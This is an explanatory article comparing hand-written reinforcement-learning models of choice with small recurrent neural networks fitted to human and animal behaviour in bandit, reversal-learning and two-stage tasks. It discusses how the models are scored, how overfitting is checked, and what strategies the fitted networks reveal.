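# Neural-network and foundation models of choice compared with classical reinforcement-learning models

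## What are the two kinds of choice model, and how are they compared?

In the study of learning, a choice model is a formula or program that takes a person's or an animal's past choices and the rewards that followed, and gives a probability for each option on the next trial. Psychologists and neuroscientists have mostly written such models by hand, and these are the classical models. A typical one keeps a running estimate of each option's reward, updates it after every outcome, and favours the option with the highest estimate. It has a few adjustable numbers, each with a name and an interpretation. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks, and even large language models, to make the same predictions without a built-in learning rule, and the networks usually predict the next choice better. How much that matters depends on what the model is for, because a model can forecast choices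 very well and still be no help in working out what the chooser wants.

### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a few very simple tasks, such as the bandit task, in which participants repeatedly choose among options that work like slot machines. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use a teaching version in which a participant makes 1,000 choices between two machines, one paying out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, without knowing which is which. Participants have little left to learn once they find the better machine, so experimenters often let the payoffs drift. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose among four options in blocks of 150 trials. A choice earned up to 100 points, and each option's average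 payoff drifted independently, so participants had to keep checking which option was best.

Reversal learning is a bandit task in which the better and worse options swap without warning. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, reanalysed data from two monkeys that completed blocks of 80 trials. One option gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and these probabilities swapped once per block, between trials 30 and 50.

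*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-stage task. Each first-stage option leads to its own second-stage state on 70% of trials and to the other option's state on the rest. The subject then chooses again, and this second choice wins money with a probability that drifts slowly. Suppose a subject chooses A, lands in the state that B usually leads to, and wins. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded (model-free choice) will pick A again. Someone who uses a map of where the options lead (model-based choice) will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the state where they won. The 17 people tested did some of both. They also tended to repeat their previous first-stage choice whether or not it had been rewarded, which neither strategy explains. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* later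 showed by simulation that planning does not improve accuracy on this task, which makes it harder to interpret planning as a sign of wanting the money more.

### The classical recipe

Nearly every reinforcement-learning model of these games has a part that learns and a part that chooses. The learning part is the delta rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the Q-value of the chosen option, a running estimate of the reward it brings, and r is the reward just received. The bracket is the prediction error, the amount by which the reward exceeded or fell short of the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to the estimate. In the simplest version, the Q-values of unchosen options stay the same.

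The choosing part is the softmax rule, which for two options reads:

P(A) = exp(βQ_A) / [exp(βQ_A) + exp(βQ_B)]

Here β is the inverse temperature. When β is zero, the model chooses at random regardless of the Q-values. As β grows, it chooses the option with the higher Q-value more often.

In a simple example, two options both start with a Q-value of 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 2. The model therefore gives each option a probability of 0.5. The subject picks A and gets a reward of 1. The prediction error is 1, so Q_A rises by half of that, to 0.5, while Q_B stays at 0. On the next trial, P(A) = e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. If the subject picks A again and gets no reward, the prediction error is −0.5, Q_A falls to 0.25 and P(A) drops to about 0.62.

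Subjects behave in ways this model does not capture, so modellers have extended it. One extension is forgetting, in which the Q-values of options the subject has not chosen recently decay towards zero or their starting values. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that when this decay rate equals the learning rate for the chosen option, each option's value is a sum of its past rewards, with weights that shrink geometrically as the rewards get older.

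The other common modification accounts for perseveration, a tendency to repeat (or avoid) recent choices whatever the reward. Wilson and Collins model it with a choice kernel, a second running average of how often the subject has recently picked an option, regardless of the outcome. The kernel has its own learning rate and inverse temperature, and is added to the Q-values inside the softmax. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, distinguish a tendency to repeat the very last choice from one that reaches several trials back, and there is evidence of the longer kind in both monkeys and people.

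Perseveration is easy to mistake for learning. In the worked example, if the kernel has a learning rate of 1 and an inverse temperature of 1, and the subject picks A and wins nothing, both Q-values stay at 0. But the kernel adds 1 to A's side of the softmax, so P(A) is 0.73, the same value that a reward produced earlier. From that one prediction, we can't tell whether the subject is likely to repeat the choice because it was rewarded or because it was the last one they made.

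Researchers can build a classical model by trying different combinations of a few such parts. Eckstein and colleagues compared 48 combinations and selected the best one, which had six parameters.

A Bayesian observer, the other main classical model, has the rules of the task built in. It tracks the probability that the world is in a particular condition, such as A currently being the good option in reversal learning, rather than estimating the value of each option. Suppose that probability starts at 0.5, and the good and bad options are rewarded with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A rewarded choice of A raises it to 0.7. An unrewarded choice of A lowers it to 0.3, just as a rewarded choice of B would, whereas a delta rule starting from zero does not change its estimate when A goes unrewarded. The observer then allows for the chance that the options have just swapped (a 5% chance lowers 0.7 to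 0.68) and passes the result through a softmax as before. Ji-An and colleagues note that the models also respond differently to surprises. When an option that has been doing badly is suddenly rewarded, the delta rule makes a large correction because the prediction error is large, but the Bayesian observer hardly changes its estimate if it already assigned a probability near one to the option being bad.

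### A network in place of the rule

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes the same inputs as a classical model, the last choice and its outcome, and gives the same output, choice probabilities. Its internal state, a small set of numbers, carries over from trial to trial, and a softmax turns it into those probabilities. The RNN differs from a classical model in that its rule for updating the state is learned rather than written by hand. The rule depends on a set of weights, which a fitting procedure adjusts until the network predicts the subject's choices as well as it can.

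The step from one to the other is smaller than it may sound. Rearranged, the delta rule is Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr: keep a share of the old value and fill the rest with something new. The gated recurrent unit, the type of network cell that Ji-An and colleagues use, does this:

h ← z·h + (1 − z)·n

where h is one of the numbers the network carries forward, z is the share it keeps and n is the new content. In the delta rule the share is a constant and the new content is simply the reward. In the network both z and n depend on the current state, the last choice and its outcome, through the fitted weights. The network can therefore change fast in some situations and slowly in others, or respond to a missing reward in one way after a good run and in another after a bad one, and no modeller has to think of these possibilities beforehand.

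Ji-An and colleagues' networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 weights, while the classical models they are compared with have 2 to 10 parameters. But a two-unit network carries only two numbers from trial to trial, the same as a delta rule with two Q-values, and Ji-An and colleagues match models on this count in their main comparisons. They also checked that the networks are flexible enough to cover the classical models. They simulated choices from delta-rule and Bayesian models, fitted networks to those choices, and found that the networks predicted them as well as the models that had generated them.

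Neuroscientists also train RNNs to perform laboratory tasks, a use that is easy to confuse with fitting them to choices because the architecture can be identical. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, adjusted each network's weights to raise the total reward it earned from its actions. The training used no human or animal choices. Tuzsus and colleagues did the same with drifting four-armed bandits. Their best network performed at a human level, but it perseverated more than people do and, unlike them, was not drawn to options with uncertain payoffs. Ji-An and colleagues trained a network for reward on the two-stage task. It earned 0.64 rewards per trial, where blind guessing gets 0.5 and perfect knowledge 0.68, and its inner workings were close to a Bayesian observer's and unlike those of the animals.

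A network trained to earn reward is best treated as a hypothesis about how to play well. A network trained to predict a subject's choices should also reproduce that subject's repetitive habits and mistakes, and it fails if it plays better than the subject did. Eckstein and colleagues state that their networks are of this second kind, as are the RNNs that compete with classical models on predictive accuracy.

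### Keeping score

The same score can measure how well a delta rule and a neural network predict a subject's choices. Before each trial, the model assigns a probability to each option. The score for that trial is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the option the subject chose. The average over trials is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and a lower NLL means better predictions.

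In the worked example, the delta rule gave A a probability of 0.73. The trial's score, where lower is better, is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the subject picks A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the subject picks B. A model that always predicts 50:50 scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693 either way, which is the chance level for two options (for four it is 1.386, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable). The delta rule therefore does better than chance if the subject picks A, and worse by a larger margin if the subject picks B. Over many trials like this one, it does better on average if the subject picks A more than 62% of the time. If 0.73 is exactly right, the average score is 0.58, and no other model can improve on that without more information, because the remaining error comes from randomness in the subject. Researchers call this best achievable score the noise ceiling. Its exact value is unknown for real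 subjects, as Wilson and Collins point out when they warn against reading the score as an absolute measure of fit.

A model can get a good score without being able to predict new choices. Wilson and Collins describe a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made. It fits the data perfectly but gives no prediction for the next choice. Any model with enough parameters can have a similar problem, fitting accidents of the data along with the regularities. Psychologists have traditionally corrected for this by adding a penalty to the score for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, adds the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of trials. Ji-An and colleagues consider this unsuitable for neural networks, because the number of weights is a poor guide to a network's flexibility and the effective number of parameters is hard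 to work out.

Cross-validation avoids the counting by fitting the model to some of the data and scoring it on the rest. Ji-An and colleagues divided each animal's data into ten parts, using eight to fit the weights, one to choose settings such as when to stop training, and one for the final score. They rotated the parts until each had been used for the final score. Eckstein and colleagues instead split the data by participant, using 690 people for fitting, 86 for choosing settings, and 86 for the final test.

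This is why one can compare a model with 5 parameters to one with 5,000. All the parameters are set before the test, without using the test choices, so having more of them doesn't automatically help. Held-out NLL falls if the extra parameters capture something regular about the chooser and rises, sometimes steeply, if they fit noise. For example, if a choice is really a coin flip, a model that gives one side a probability of 0.99 has an NLL of about 0.01 half the time and 4.6 the other half. The average is 2.3, more than three times the 0.69 it would get by giving each side 0.5. The larger model can therefore do worse than the smaller one, and with few trials per subject it does.

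The comparison is not perfectly even, at least when researchers fit a single model to a whole population. A delta rule with one learning rate for everybody treats all participants alike, while a network can use someone's first twenty choices to identify what sort of player they are and adjust its predictions for the rest. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that some of a network's lead could come from distinguishing between people in this way rather than from better describing how each person learns, but their additional analyses ruled this out as the explanation for their key results.

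### Where the reward comes from

During fitting and scoring, the reward is a column in the data file. In Zhu and colleagues' formal description of the problem, the data are the subject's choices and the rewards, and the unknowns are the learning rate, the sensitivity to reward and the values that follow from them. They note that if a modeller decides to count an unrewarded trial as −1 instead of 0, only the data change. The fit can scale the reward up or down, but the experimenter decides which events count as rewards.

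Even in the laboratory, deciding what counts as a reward is partly a guess. Eckstein and colleagues paid their participants £12 an hour with no bonus for performance, so the points in the bandit game had no monetary value. People still tried to earn them, presumably because scoring well was the goal of the task. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* treats this as a general feature of human learning: people can value a new outcome because it serves their current goal, even if it has no link to food or money. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* builds the idea into the learning rule by defining an outcome's value as a weighted mix of the outcome itself and a yes-or-no signal for whether it met the goal.

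Value inference works out unknown rewards from observed choices. Economists have methods for this, and so do machine-learning researchers, who call it inverse reinforcement learning. The usual approach, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes it, assumes that one already knows how the chooser turns rewards into behaviour and then solves for the rewards. In a bandit experiment, by contrast, the researcher knows the rewards and has to infer how the chooser responds to them. The two can be used in sequence, and *Supervised Reward Inference* cites earlier work that used tasks with known rewards to fit a model of the person for later use where the rewards are unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which deals with choosers who are still learning which options are rewarding, joins a line of work holding that one has to model people correctly to identify their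 rewards correctly. For example, a learner may pick a bad option from ignorance, and an observer who overlooks this will conclude that the learner likes it.

The best predictor is not necessarily the best model of the person for this purpose. Suppose a data file mistakenly codes reward as 0 and no reward as 1. The delta rule now fits badly, because it assumes that a larger r makes a choice more attractive. The network predicts as well as before, because training finds different weights and biases for that input. It uses the outcome only to help predict the next choice, so it doesn't need to represent reward as something good.

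A model can predict choices well even if it ignores reward. Wilson and Collins recount a demonstration by Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a reward learner on a reversal task and fitted two simple models to its choices. One model repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and otherwise switched. The other repeated past choices regardless of reward. This second model fit better on every quantitative measure, because a successful learner often repeats its choices. But it failed in open-loop simulation, where a model performs the task using its own history instead of the subject's, because it kept choosing the good option after that option had turned bad.

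Economists have long made this distinction. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate methods that summarise or imitate behaviour from methods that recover preferences. They add that preferences are hard to recover because more than one set of rewards can explain the same choices. To show why recovering them is useful, they give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has been among the highest in the world for so long, and has varied so little, that past purchases provide almost no evidence about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, as judged by the citizens' own estimated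 preferences. A model that only forecasts purchases can't be used to calculate this because it doesn't estimate preferences.

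## How much better do small recurrent networks predict choices?

*Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) was an early comparison of RNNs and classical models on human choices. In the experiment, 101 people pressed a left or right button to win M&M's or barbecue-flavoured crackers. Of these, 34 had unipolar depression, 33 had bipolar disorder and 34 were healthy controls. Each person played twelve 40-second blocks, pressing about 110 times per block. The better button gave a snack on 25%, 12.5% or 8% of presses, depending on the block, and the worse one on 5%.

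The researchers first tried two standard classical models, a delta rule with a softmax and the same model with an added tendency to repeat the last choice. Neither could describe what people did after winning. In the healthy and depressed groups, people were about 11 percentage points less likely to press a button again if it had just produced a snack. In a delta rule, a reward raises the value of the chosen button, so both models predict the opposite whatever their parameters. The urge to switch after a win was weaker when the button had already produced several snacks, so people left the worse button sooner and still pressed the better one more often overall.

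Dezfouli and colleagues then built a stronger classical model, with 12 parameters. It keeps two values and two choice histories for each button, each with its own learning rate, and a high value can count against a button. They also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the next press from a weighted sum of the last 18 presses and outcomes. Their RNN had 10 units (580 weights) or 20 units (1,960 weights), depending on the group. They fitted each model to everyone in a group except one person, scored it on that person's presses, and repeated this for each person.

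The RNN scored better than the regression, the best-scoring classical model, in all three groups. Its NLL was lower by 0.069 for the healthy group, 0.107 for depression and 0.128 for bipolar disorder. Because NLL is a logarithm, a gap of 0.069 means the network typically gave the button people pressed a probability about 7% higher, for example 0.64 where the regression gave 0.60. The other two gaps correspond to about 11% and 14%.

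Part of this lead probably came from a habit that the classical models missed. People in the bipolar group, and to some extent those with depression, tended to match the lengths of successive runs. After three presses on the left, for example, they would make about three on the right. Many runs were a single press (45% in the bipolar group, 37% in the depressed group and 17% in the healthy group). The regression and the stronger classical model could reproduce some of this single-press alternation, but not the longer matched runs. The classical model still failed with ten values per button and 140 parameters. The RNN reproduced the runs even though no one had anticipated them.

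When the researchers let the RNN play the game by itself, it chose the better button more often than the other, although nothing in its structure specifies that a snack is desirable. The gap was smaller than in people, at 19 percentage points compared with 27 in the healthy group.

One weakness of the study is that, because the sample was small, the researchers chose the network's size and training time using the same people they tested it on, though choosing these settings from the other two groups gave similar scores. Another is that each group shared one network, which could have inferred what kind of player a person was from their early presses. Eckstein and colleagues later raised the same concern about their own networks. The better predictions also did little to improve diagnosis. When the researchers guessed each person's diagnosis from which group's model fitted best, the RNN was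 right 52% of the time, against 50% for the stronger classical model and 46% for the regression.

### Eight datasets from four species

Ji-An and colleagues fitted much smaller networks to individual subjects, reanalysing eight existing datasets from six tasks. Animals did reversal learning, a simplified two-stage task in which only the first choice matters, and a harder version in which the map from first choices to second-stage states also flips occasionally. People did a three-option reversal task, a four-option drifting bandit, and the original two-stage task.

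| Task | Subjects | Trials per subject (average for animals) | Units needed for the best predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 7,800 | 1–2 |
| Reversal learning | 10 mice | 6,700 | 1–2 |
| Simplified two-stage | 4 rats | 8,500 | 1–2 |
| Simplified two-stage | 10 mice | 13,400 | 1–2 |
| Two-stage with a changing map | 17 mice | 13,500 | 1–4 |
| Three-armed reversal | 1,010 people | 160 | 5–20 |
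| Four-armed drifting bandit | 918 people | 150 | 5–20 |
| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 200 | 5–20 |

For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models. These included delta rules, planners that use the map of the task, and Bayesian observers, along with variants that add forgetting, perseveration or a bias towards one side. An RNN had the lowest held-out NLL in every animal dataset. A one-unit network also predicted choices better than every classical model that carries one variable from trial to trial, a two-unit network did better than every model that carries two, and so on. The networks did better even than the Bayesian observers, which have the rules of the task built in, and Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the animals do not behave optimally.

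Averaged over the animals in a task, networks with two units predicted the monkeys' choices best, two units did about as well as any other number for the rats, and four were best for the mice with the changing map. Larger networks, with up to 20 units, were statistically no better, and in some cases they were worse because there was too little data to fit the extra weights. Ji-An and colleagues use the number of units after which predictions stop improving as an estimate of how many things an animal keeps track of. They warn that limited data or a variable that changes very slowly can make this estimate too low, and that strongly nonlinear behaviour can make it too high.

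Predicting human choices took networks of 5 to 20 units, and 50 units did about equally well. The human tasks have more options, and one has graded rewards, so the tasks probably explain some of the difference from the animals. Networks with only two to four units already predicted human choices better than classical models with the same number of variables. However, the networks were compared with fewer classical models than for the animals. The three standard models used on each of the two human bandit tasks were a delta rule, a delta rule with forgetting, and one with both forgetting and perseveration. A better-chosen classical model might have come closer, although in Eckstein and colleagues' four-armed bandit, the network's accuracy was 68%, compared with 61% for the best of 48 classical models.

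Ji-An and colleagues describe the improvements as statistically significant but, in some cases, "numerically modest". They plot the scores without listing them, so the exact gaps are hard to give. In the plots in their October 2024 preprint, the marked NLL values span 0.08 (from 0.60 to 0.68) for one of the three main animal tasks and 0.15 for each of the other two. These ranges cover all the classical models as well as the networks, so the best network and the best classical model are probably a few hundredths apart.

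A gap of 0.02, for example, would mean that the network typically gives the chosen option a 2% higher probability than the classical model does. Over 1,000 trials, the gap adds up to 20, which makes the whole sequence of choices e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times more probable under the network. A very small improvement per trial can therefore be statistically clear. Its size relative to the best possible improvement depends on the noise ceiling. If the best achievable score on a two-option task were 0.58, any model could improve on chance by only 0.11, and 0.02 would be nearly a fifth of that.

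### Checking for overfitting

Even when a network predicts real animals' choices better than classical models do, we can't tell how much room for improvement remains, because the highest achievable accuracy (the noise ceiling) is unknown. Ji-An and colleagues tested tiny RNNs on choices simulated by delta-rule and Bayesian models. The best possible predictor of those choices is the model that generated them, and the tiny RNNs predicted them equally well.

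Overfitting is also easy to recognise in simulated players, because an overfitted network would predict the training data better than the true model does and new data worse. Neither happened, and the best network had as many units as the true model had variables.

If the monkeys were delta-rule learners, the network and the delta rule should have predicted their choices equally well, as they did for simulated delta-rule players. The network predicted them better, so the monkeys must do something that the delta rule leaves out. The networks were small enough for Ji-An and colleagues to examine what that was, and they found, among other things, learning rates that change with the animal's current preference.

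### Making do with less data

The main practical obstacle is that the networks need a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues found that a network fitted to a single subject needed between 500 and 3,000 trials to predict choices better than the classical models, and its predictions deteriorated quickly with fewer. Animal experiments often reach these numbers because a mouse can repeat the same task daily for weeks, but the people in the three human datasets did only 150 to 200 trials each.

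Ji-An and colleagues got around this with knowledge distillation, in which a large network helps to train a small one. They first trained a teacher, an RNN with 20 units, on the choices of all the subjects together. Its inputs were the last choice, the outcome of that choice, and a label for the subject, which the network converted into a short list of numbers learned during training. The teacher could therefore learn what subjects had in common and still make different predictions for each one. Then they ran the teacher through one subject's history and recorded the probability it assigned to each option on every trial. Finally, they trained a tiny student network on that subject's history alone, using the teacher's probabilities as the target instead of the subject's actual choices.

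The probabilities are a better target because a single choice contains little information. Suppose a mouse goes left 80% of the time after a certain sequence of wins and losses. A network trained on choices is given only "left" or "right" each time, and needs many such cases to distinguish 80% from 60%. The teacher has already pooled similar cases from this mouse and the others, so the student can get a figure close to 80% from one example. But if the teacher's estimate for this mouse is wrong, the student will learn the same error.

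They tested this in detail on one representative mouse from the task with the changing map. They set aside a quarter of its trials for the final test and drew training sets of different sizes from the rest. A network trained only on the mouse's own choices needed about 3,000 trials to beat the best model-free classical model with the same number of variables, while the distilled student needed 350.

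Needing less data helps anyone who can collect only 350 trials per subject, but the student's teacher was also trained on roughly 200,000 trials from the other 16 mice. Classical models can use group data too, through hierarchical fitting, which pulls each subject's parameters towards the group's average. Dezfouli and colleagues mention that researchers already do this with reinforcement-learning models. Ji-An and colleagues fitted their classical models by plain maximum likelihood, so some of the student's advantage at 350 trials may come from pooling data across mice and would shrink if the classical models did the same.

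All the human results above come from distilled student networks. Each person did only one block of trials, so Ji-An and colleagues randomly divided its trials between fitting, choosing settings and testing. On the four-armed bandit, for example, these sets had 110, 20 and 20 trials. Cutting the block into three consecutive parts would have meant training on a person's early learning and testing on their later play. The model still receives the full history up to each trial, so a test choice can be an input when the model predicts a later trial, but it is never a training target. The researchers checked on artificial choices that this does not leak the answers.

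### How much of the noise is missed structure?

A classical model treats choices its learning rule can't explain as randomness in the softmax. If the rule is wrong, the best-fitting inverse temperature drops, and the person looks more random than they are. For example, a delta rule treats the matched runs in Dezfouli and colleagues' data as noise, but the RNN captures the pattern. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore suggest using the RNN as a benchmark. A modeller can't tell from the classical model alone whether to keep improving it, but if a flexible network predicts much better, the choices contain structure that the classical model misses.

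Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, tested this on 300 simulated players doing a two-stage task. One hundred players followed each of three rules, with varying amounts of randomness. For each rule, only the true model predicted the players better than the RNN did. Ger and colleagues then imagined a laboratory that knows only one of the rules and concludes that a player is following another if the RNN predicts that player better than the laboratory's model does. This gave the right answer for about 86% of players, compared with 70% when a logistic regression replaced the RNN.

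Ger and colleagues next applied the method to 54 people who had done a two-stage task three times. A standard model, which mixes model-free and model-based choice, predicted the choices of people with lower IQ scores somewhat less well. The RNN predicted better on average, but its advantage was about the same at every IQ level. They tentatively concluded that people with lower scores choose more noisily, rather than following a different rule that the standard model lacks. The evidence is thin, because the correlation between IQ and how well the standard model predicted was only 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.55. The sessions were also months apart, so a person who changed strategy in between would appear noisy when a model trained on one session was tested on another.

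*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question, combined data from 1,392 people who had played 169,376 games of the Horizon Task. In each game, a person chooses between two slot machines whose payouts vary around different averages. The experimenter dictates the first four plays to control what the person knows about each machine. The person then makes either one free choice (the short horizon) or six (the long horizon). Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six choices, because the person can use what they learn in later choices.

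Luo and colleagues mostly analysed the first free choice, where people in short and long games have seen the same kind of evidence. The usual model for it is a logistic formula with three parameters:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B)/η))

ΔR is the difference between the average payouts seen so far from machines A and B. ΔI is 1 if A is the less familiar machine, −1 if B is, and 0 if the person has seen both equally often. α is the bonus for trying the less familiar machine, B is a bias towards one side, and η is the decision noise. When researchers fit this formula separately to short and long games, the estimated noise is higher in the long ones. People seem to choose more erratically when exploring is worth more, which psychologists call random exploration.

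The extra noise could also be a pattern too complicated for three parameters to capture. If so, more flexible models should improve predictions more in long games than in short ones, and the difference in predictability should shrink. Luo and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of network, from a recurrent network with two units to a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

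The networks fit better than the logistic formula. Luo and colleagues measured this with a pseudo-R², the fraction by which a model lowers the NLL of a baseline that always predicts the same probability. It was 0.217 for the formula, 0.312 for the two-unit network and 0.385 for the best network. The typical probability given to the machine a person chose was about 0.58 for the formula, 0.62 for the two-unit network and 0.65 for the best network.

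The networks in this comparison also received each player's identity. Luo and colleagues report accuracy for different kinds of input, which shows how much the identity mattered. The networks' figures are averages over the architectures.

| What the networks could use | Formula: short games | Formula: long games | Networks: short games | Networks: long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current game | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
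| The current game and who is playing | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| The current game, each person's first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| The current game and earlier games | 79.9% | 73.7% | 78.4% | 73.0% |

(In the second and fourth rows, the formula has separate parameters for each person.)

With only the current game as input, the networks were no more accurate than the formula. If most players follow a general rule that the formula lacks, it did not help the networks predict more choices correctly. When the input also identified the player, their accuracy rose by 0.8 points in short games and 2.8 points in long ones. They were then about two points more accurate than the formula fitted to each person separately. This lead is small next to the improvement in pseudo-R², so much of that improvement probably comes from more accurate probabilities rather than more correct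 predictions.

Long games stayed harder to predict than short ones in every row and for every architecture. With player identity, the difference in accuracy was 6.0 points for the networks and 6.1 for the formula. Luo and colleagues think the networks may have recovered some structure in long games, because the difference narrowed from 11.3 to 7.5 points in people's first games. But the networks were less accurate than the formula on both short and long first games, and the difference narrowed because they lost more accuracy on the short ones. They probably had too little data, with only one game per person to learn from.

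The test with earlier games is also weaker than it sounds, because the networks could carry over information only about the forced plays from one game to the next. They had no record of the person's earlier free choices, where one would expect to find habits such as always trying the left machine first.

In the long games, prediction accuracy rose across the six free choices as fewer remained, though even the last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game. This fits the idea that people choose more erratically when they have more time left to benefit from exploring.

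So the extra variability in long games isn't simply due to the formula being too rigid. Luo and colleagues go further in their title, and in their abstract they write that random exploration "truly is substantially random". They are more careful in their discussion, where they accept that the remaining difference doesn't by itself establish true randomness. A network's error sets only an upper limit on randomness, because a better network or more information could always lower it. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues gave people identical games twice. Some of the variability was the same both times, but a substantial part was not. That part may not all be random either, because people playing the second time have a different recent history and may be more tired or bored.

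Luo and colleagues list several possible influences that nobody recorded, including where people were looking, small movements, attention, arousal and boredom. These could explain why long games are harder to predict, without any added randomness. The formula divides the payout difference by η, so a higher η is mathematically the same as giving less weight to the payouts seen so far. People could reasonably do that at the start of a long game, when they have five more choices to make up for a bad one. Other influences, such as which machine the person happened to be looking at, would then matter more, and would look like noise to an observer who records only choices and payouts. Luo and colleagues propose adding eye tracking, video and measures such as pupil size and heart rate to see how much of this apparent noise becomes predictable.

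## What strategies do the small networks reveal?

A network with one unit carries a single number from trial to trial, so one graph can show everything it does after a reward or no reward. Ji-An and colleagues drew such graphs for networks fitted to individual animals, to look for behaviour that classical models did not include.

### Reading a one-unit network

The graphs use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B:

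L = ln[P(A)/P(B)]

A logit of 0 means indifference, a logit of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing A, and a logit of 3 means a 95% chance. Negative logits favour B in the same way. For a delta rule with a softmax, the logit is β(Q_A − Q_B), the inverse temperature times the difference between the Q-values. The logit change, ΔL, is the next trial's logit minus the current one.

In each trial of a reversal-learning task, the subject picks A or B and either gets a reward or doesn't, so there are four types of trial. In a one-unit network, the change in the logit, ΔL, depends only on the current logit, L, and the type of trial. Plotting ΔL against L therefore gives four curves, which together form the phase portrait. A trial shifts preference towards A where its curve is above zero and towards B where it is below zero.

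A fixed point is a logit at which the curve for one type of trial crosses zero, so a trial of that type leaves the preference unchanged. It is stable if the curve's slope there is between −2 and 0, because nearby logits then move closer to it with every such trial. For example, if a subject kept choosing A and winning, the logit would settle at the stable fixed point of the curve for rewarded A choices.

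Ji-An and colleagues fitted a one-variable version of the delta rule, in which Q_B is always −Q_A. A rewarded choice of A changes the logit L by ΔL = α(2β − L), and an unrewarded choice of either option changes it by ΔL = −αL. The rule's portrait therefore consists of straight lines with slope −α. With a learning rate (α) of 0.5 and an inverse temperature (β) of 1.5, a run of rewards for A moves the logit toward 3, a run of rewards for B moves it toward −3, and each unrewarded trial halves it.

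A Bayesian observer treats an unrewarded choice of A like a rewarded choice of B, so its four curves merge into two. A run of failures with A therefore leads it to firmly prefer B, whereas a delta-rule learner only returns to indifference. The curves also bend. For the observer in the earlier example, the belief that A is the good option levels off at about 0.08 after a long run of evidence against A. A reward for A then raises that belief by 0.12, compared with 0.18 if the observer had been undecided. In the delta-rule example, the surprising reward has the larger effect, moving the logit by 3 from −3 but by only 1.5 from 0.

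| | Delta rule | Bayesian observer | Network fitted to a monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a run of unrewarded A choices | Indifference | Strong preference for B | Indifference |
| After a reward for the disfavoured option | Large change | Small change | Large change |
| Shape of the curves | Straight | Curved | Curved |
| Curves that coincide | The two unrewarded ones | Rewarded A with unrewarded B, and rewarded B with unrewarded A | The two unrewarded ones, except at strong preferences |

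### What the animals do differently

The last column describes a one-unit network that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to one of the two monkeys. The network resembles the delta rule much more than the Bayesian observer, but its portrait has three features that they found in none of the classical models they fitted.

Each feature may concern a value, a habit or neither. A variable behaves like a value if rewards for an option raise it and missed rewards lower it, and like a habit if choosing the option raises it whatever the outcome.

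One feature is a learning rate that depends on the current preference. The effective learning rate, ΔL/(L* − L), is the share of the remaining distance to the fixed point L* that one trial covers. This share is constant along a straight line but varies with L along the monkey's curves. The logit can still be read as a difference in value, because only the speed of learning has changed.

Another strategy is perseveration that depends on the current preference. The curves for unrewarded A and unrewarded B separate only when the monkey already strongly prefers one option, whereas a fixed tendency to repeat the last choice would keep them the same distance apart at every logit. This looks like a habit because it is an effect of unrewarded choices, but it depends on the same number that carries the effects of reward.

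The third is a bias that appears only with rewards. The fixed point for rewarded A choices is further from zero than the one for rewarded B choices, while unrewarded trials still lead to indifference. The monkey may have valued rewards from A more, or it may have valued both equally but learned more strongly from rewards for choosing A. The choices alone fit both explanations.

Ji-An and colleagues checked these patterns with targeted tests and with a classifier. For the classifier, they simulated choices from the fitted networks and from classical models, trained another RNN to tell the two apart, and applied it to the animals' real choices. The classifier tests the network as a whole and can't by itself confirm any single pattern, because the two sets of simulated choices differ in every way the models do.

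### Rewards that lead to indifference

Each choice in the two-stage task can lead to either state, which makes eight types of trial, and a phase portrait with a curve for each is crowded. Ji-An and colleagues therefore summarise each curve by its preference setpoint, which is its fixed point divided by the largest fixed point of any curve. A setpoint of 1 means that repeating this type of trial would eventually produce the strongest preference for A, −1 means the same for B, and 0 means indifference.

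A reward that follows a rare transition makes a model-free learner more likely to repeat its choice and a planner more likely to switch. In the networks fitted to the rats, the setpoint for these trials was close to 0, so the reward moved the rat towards having no preference. Ji-An and colleagues call this reward-induced indifference. They found it in several rats and mice, and in a weaker form in the task where the map changes. A model that mixes model-free choice with planning could produce the same result if the two effects cancelled out, but none of their classical models showed it.

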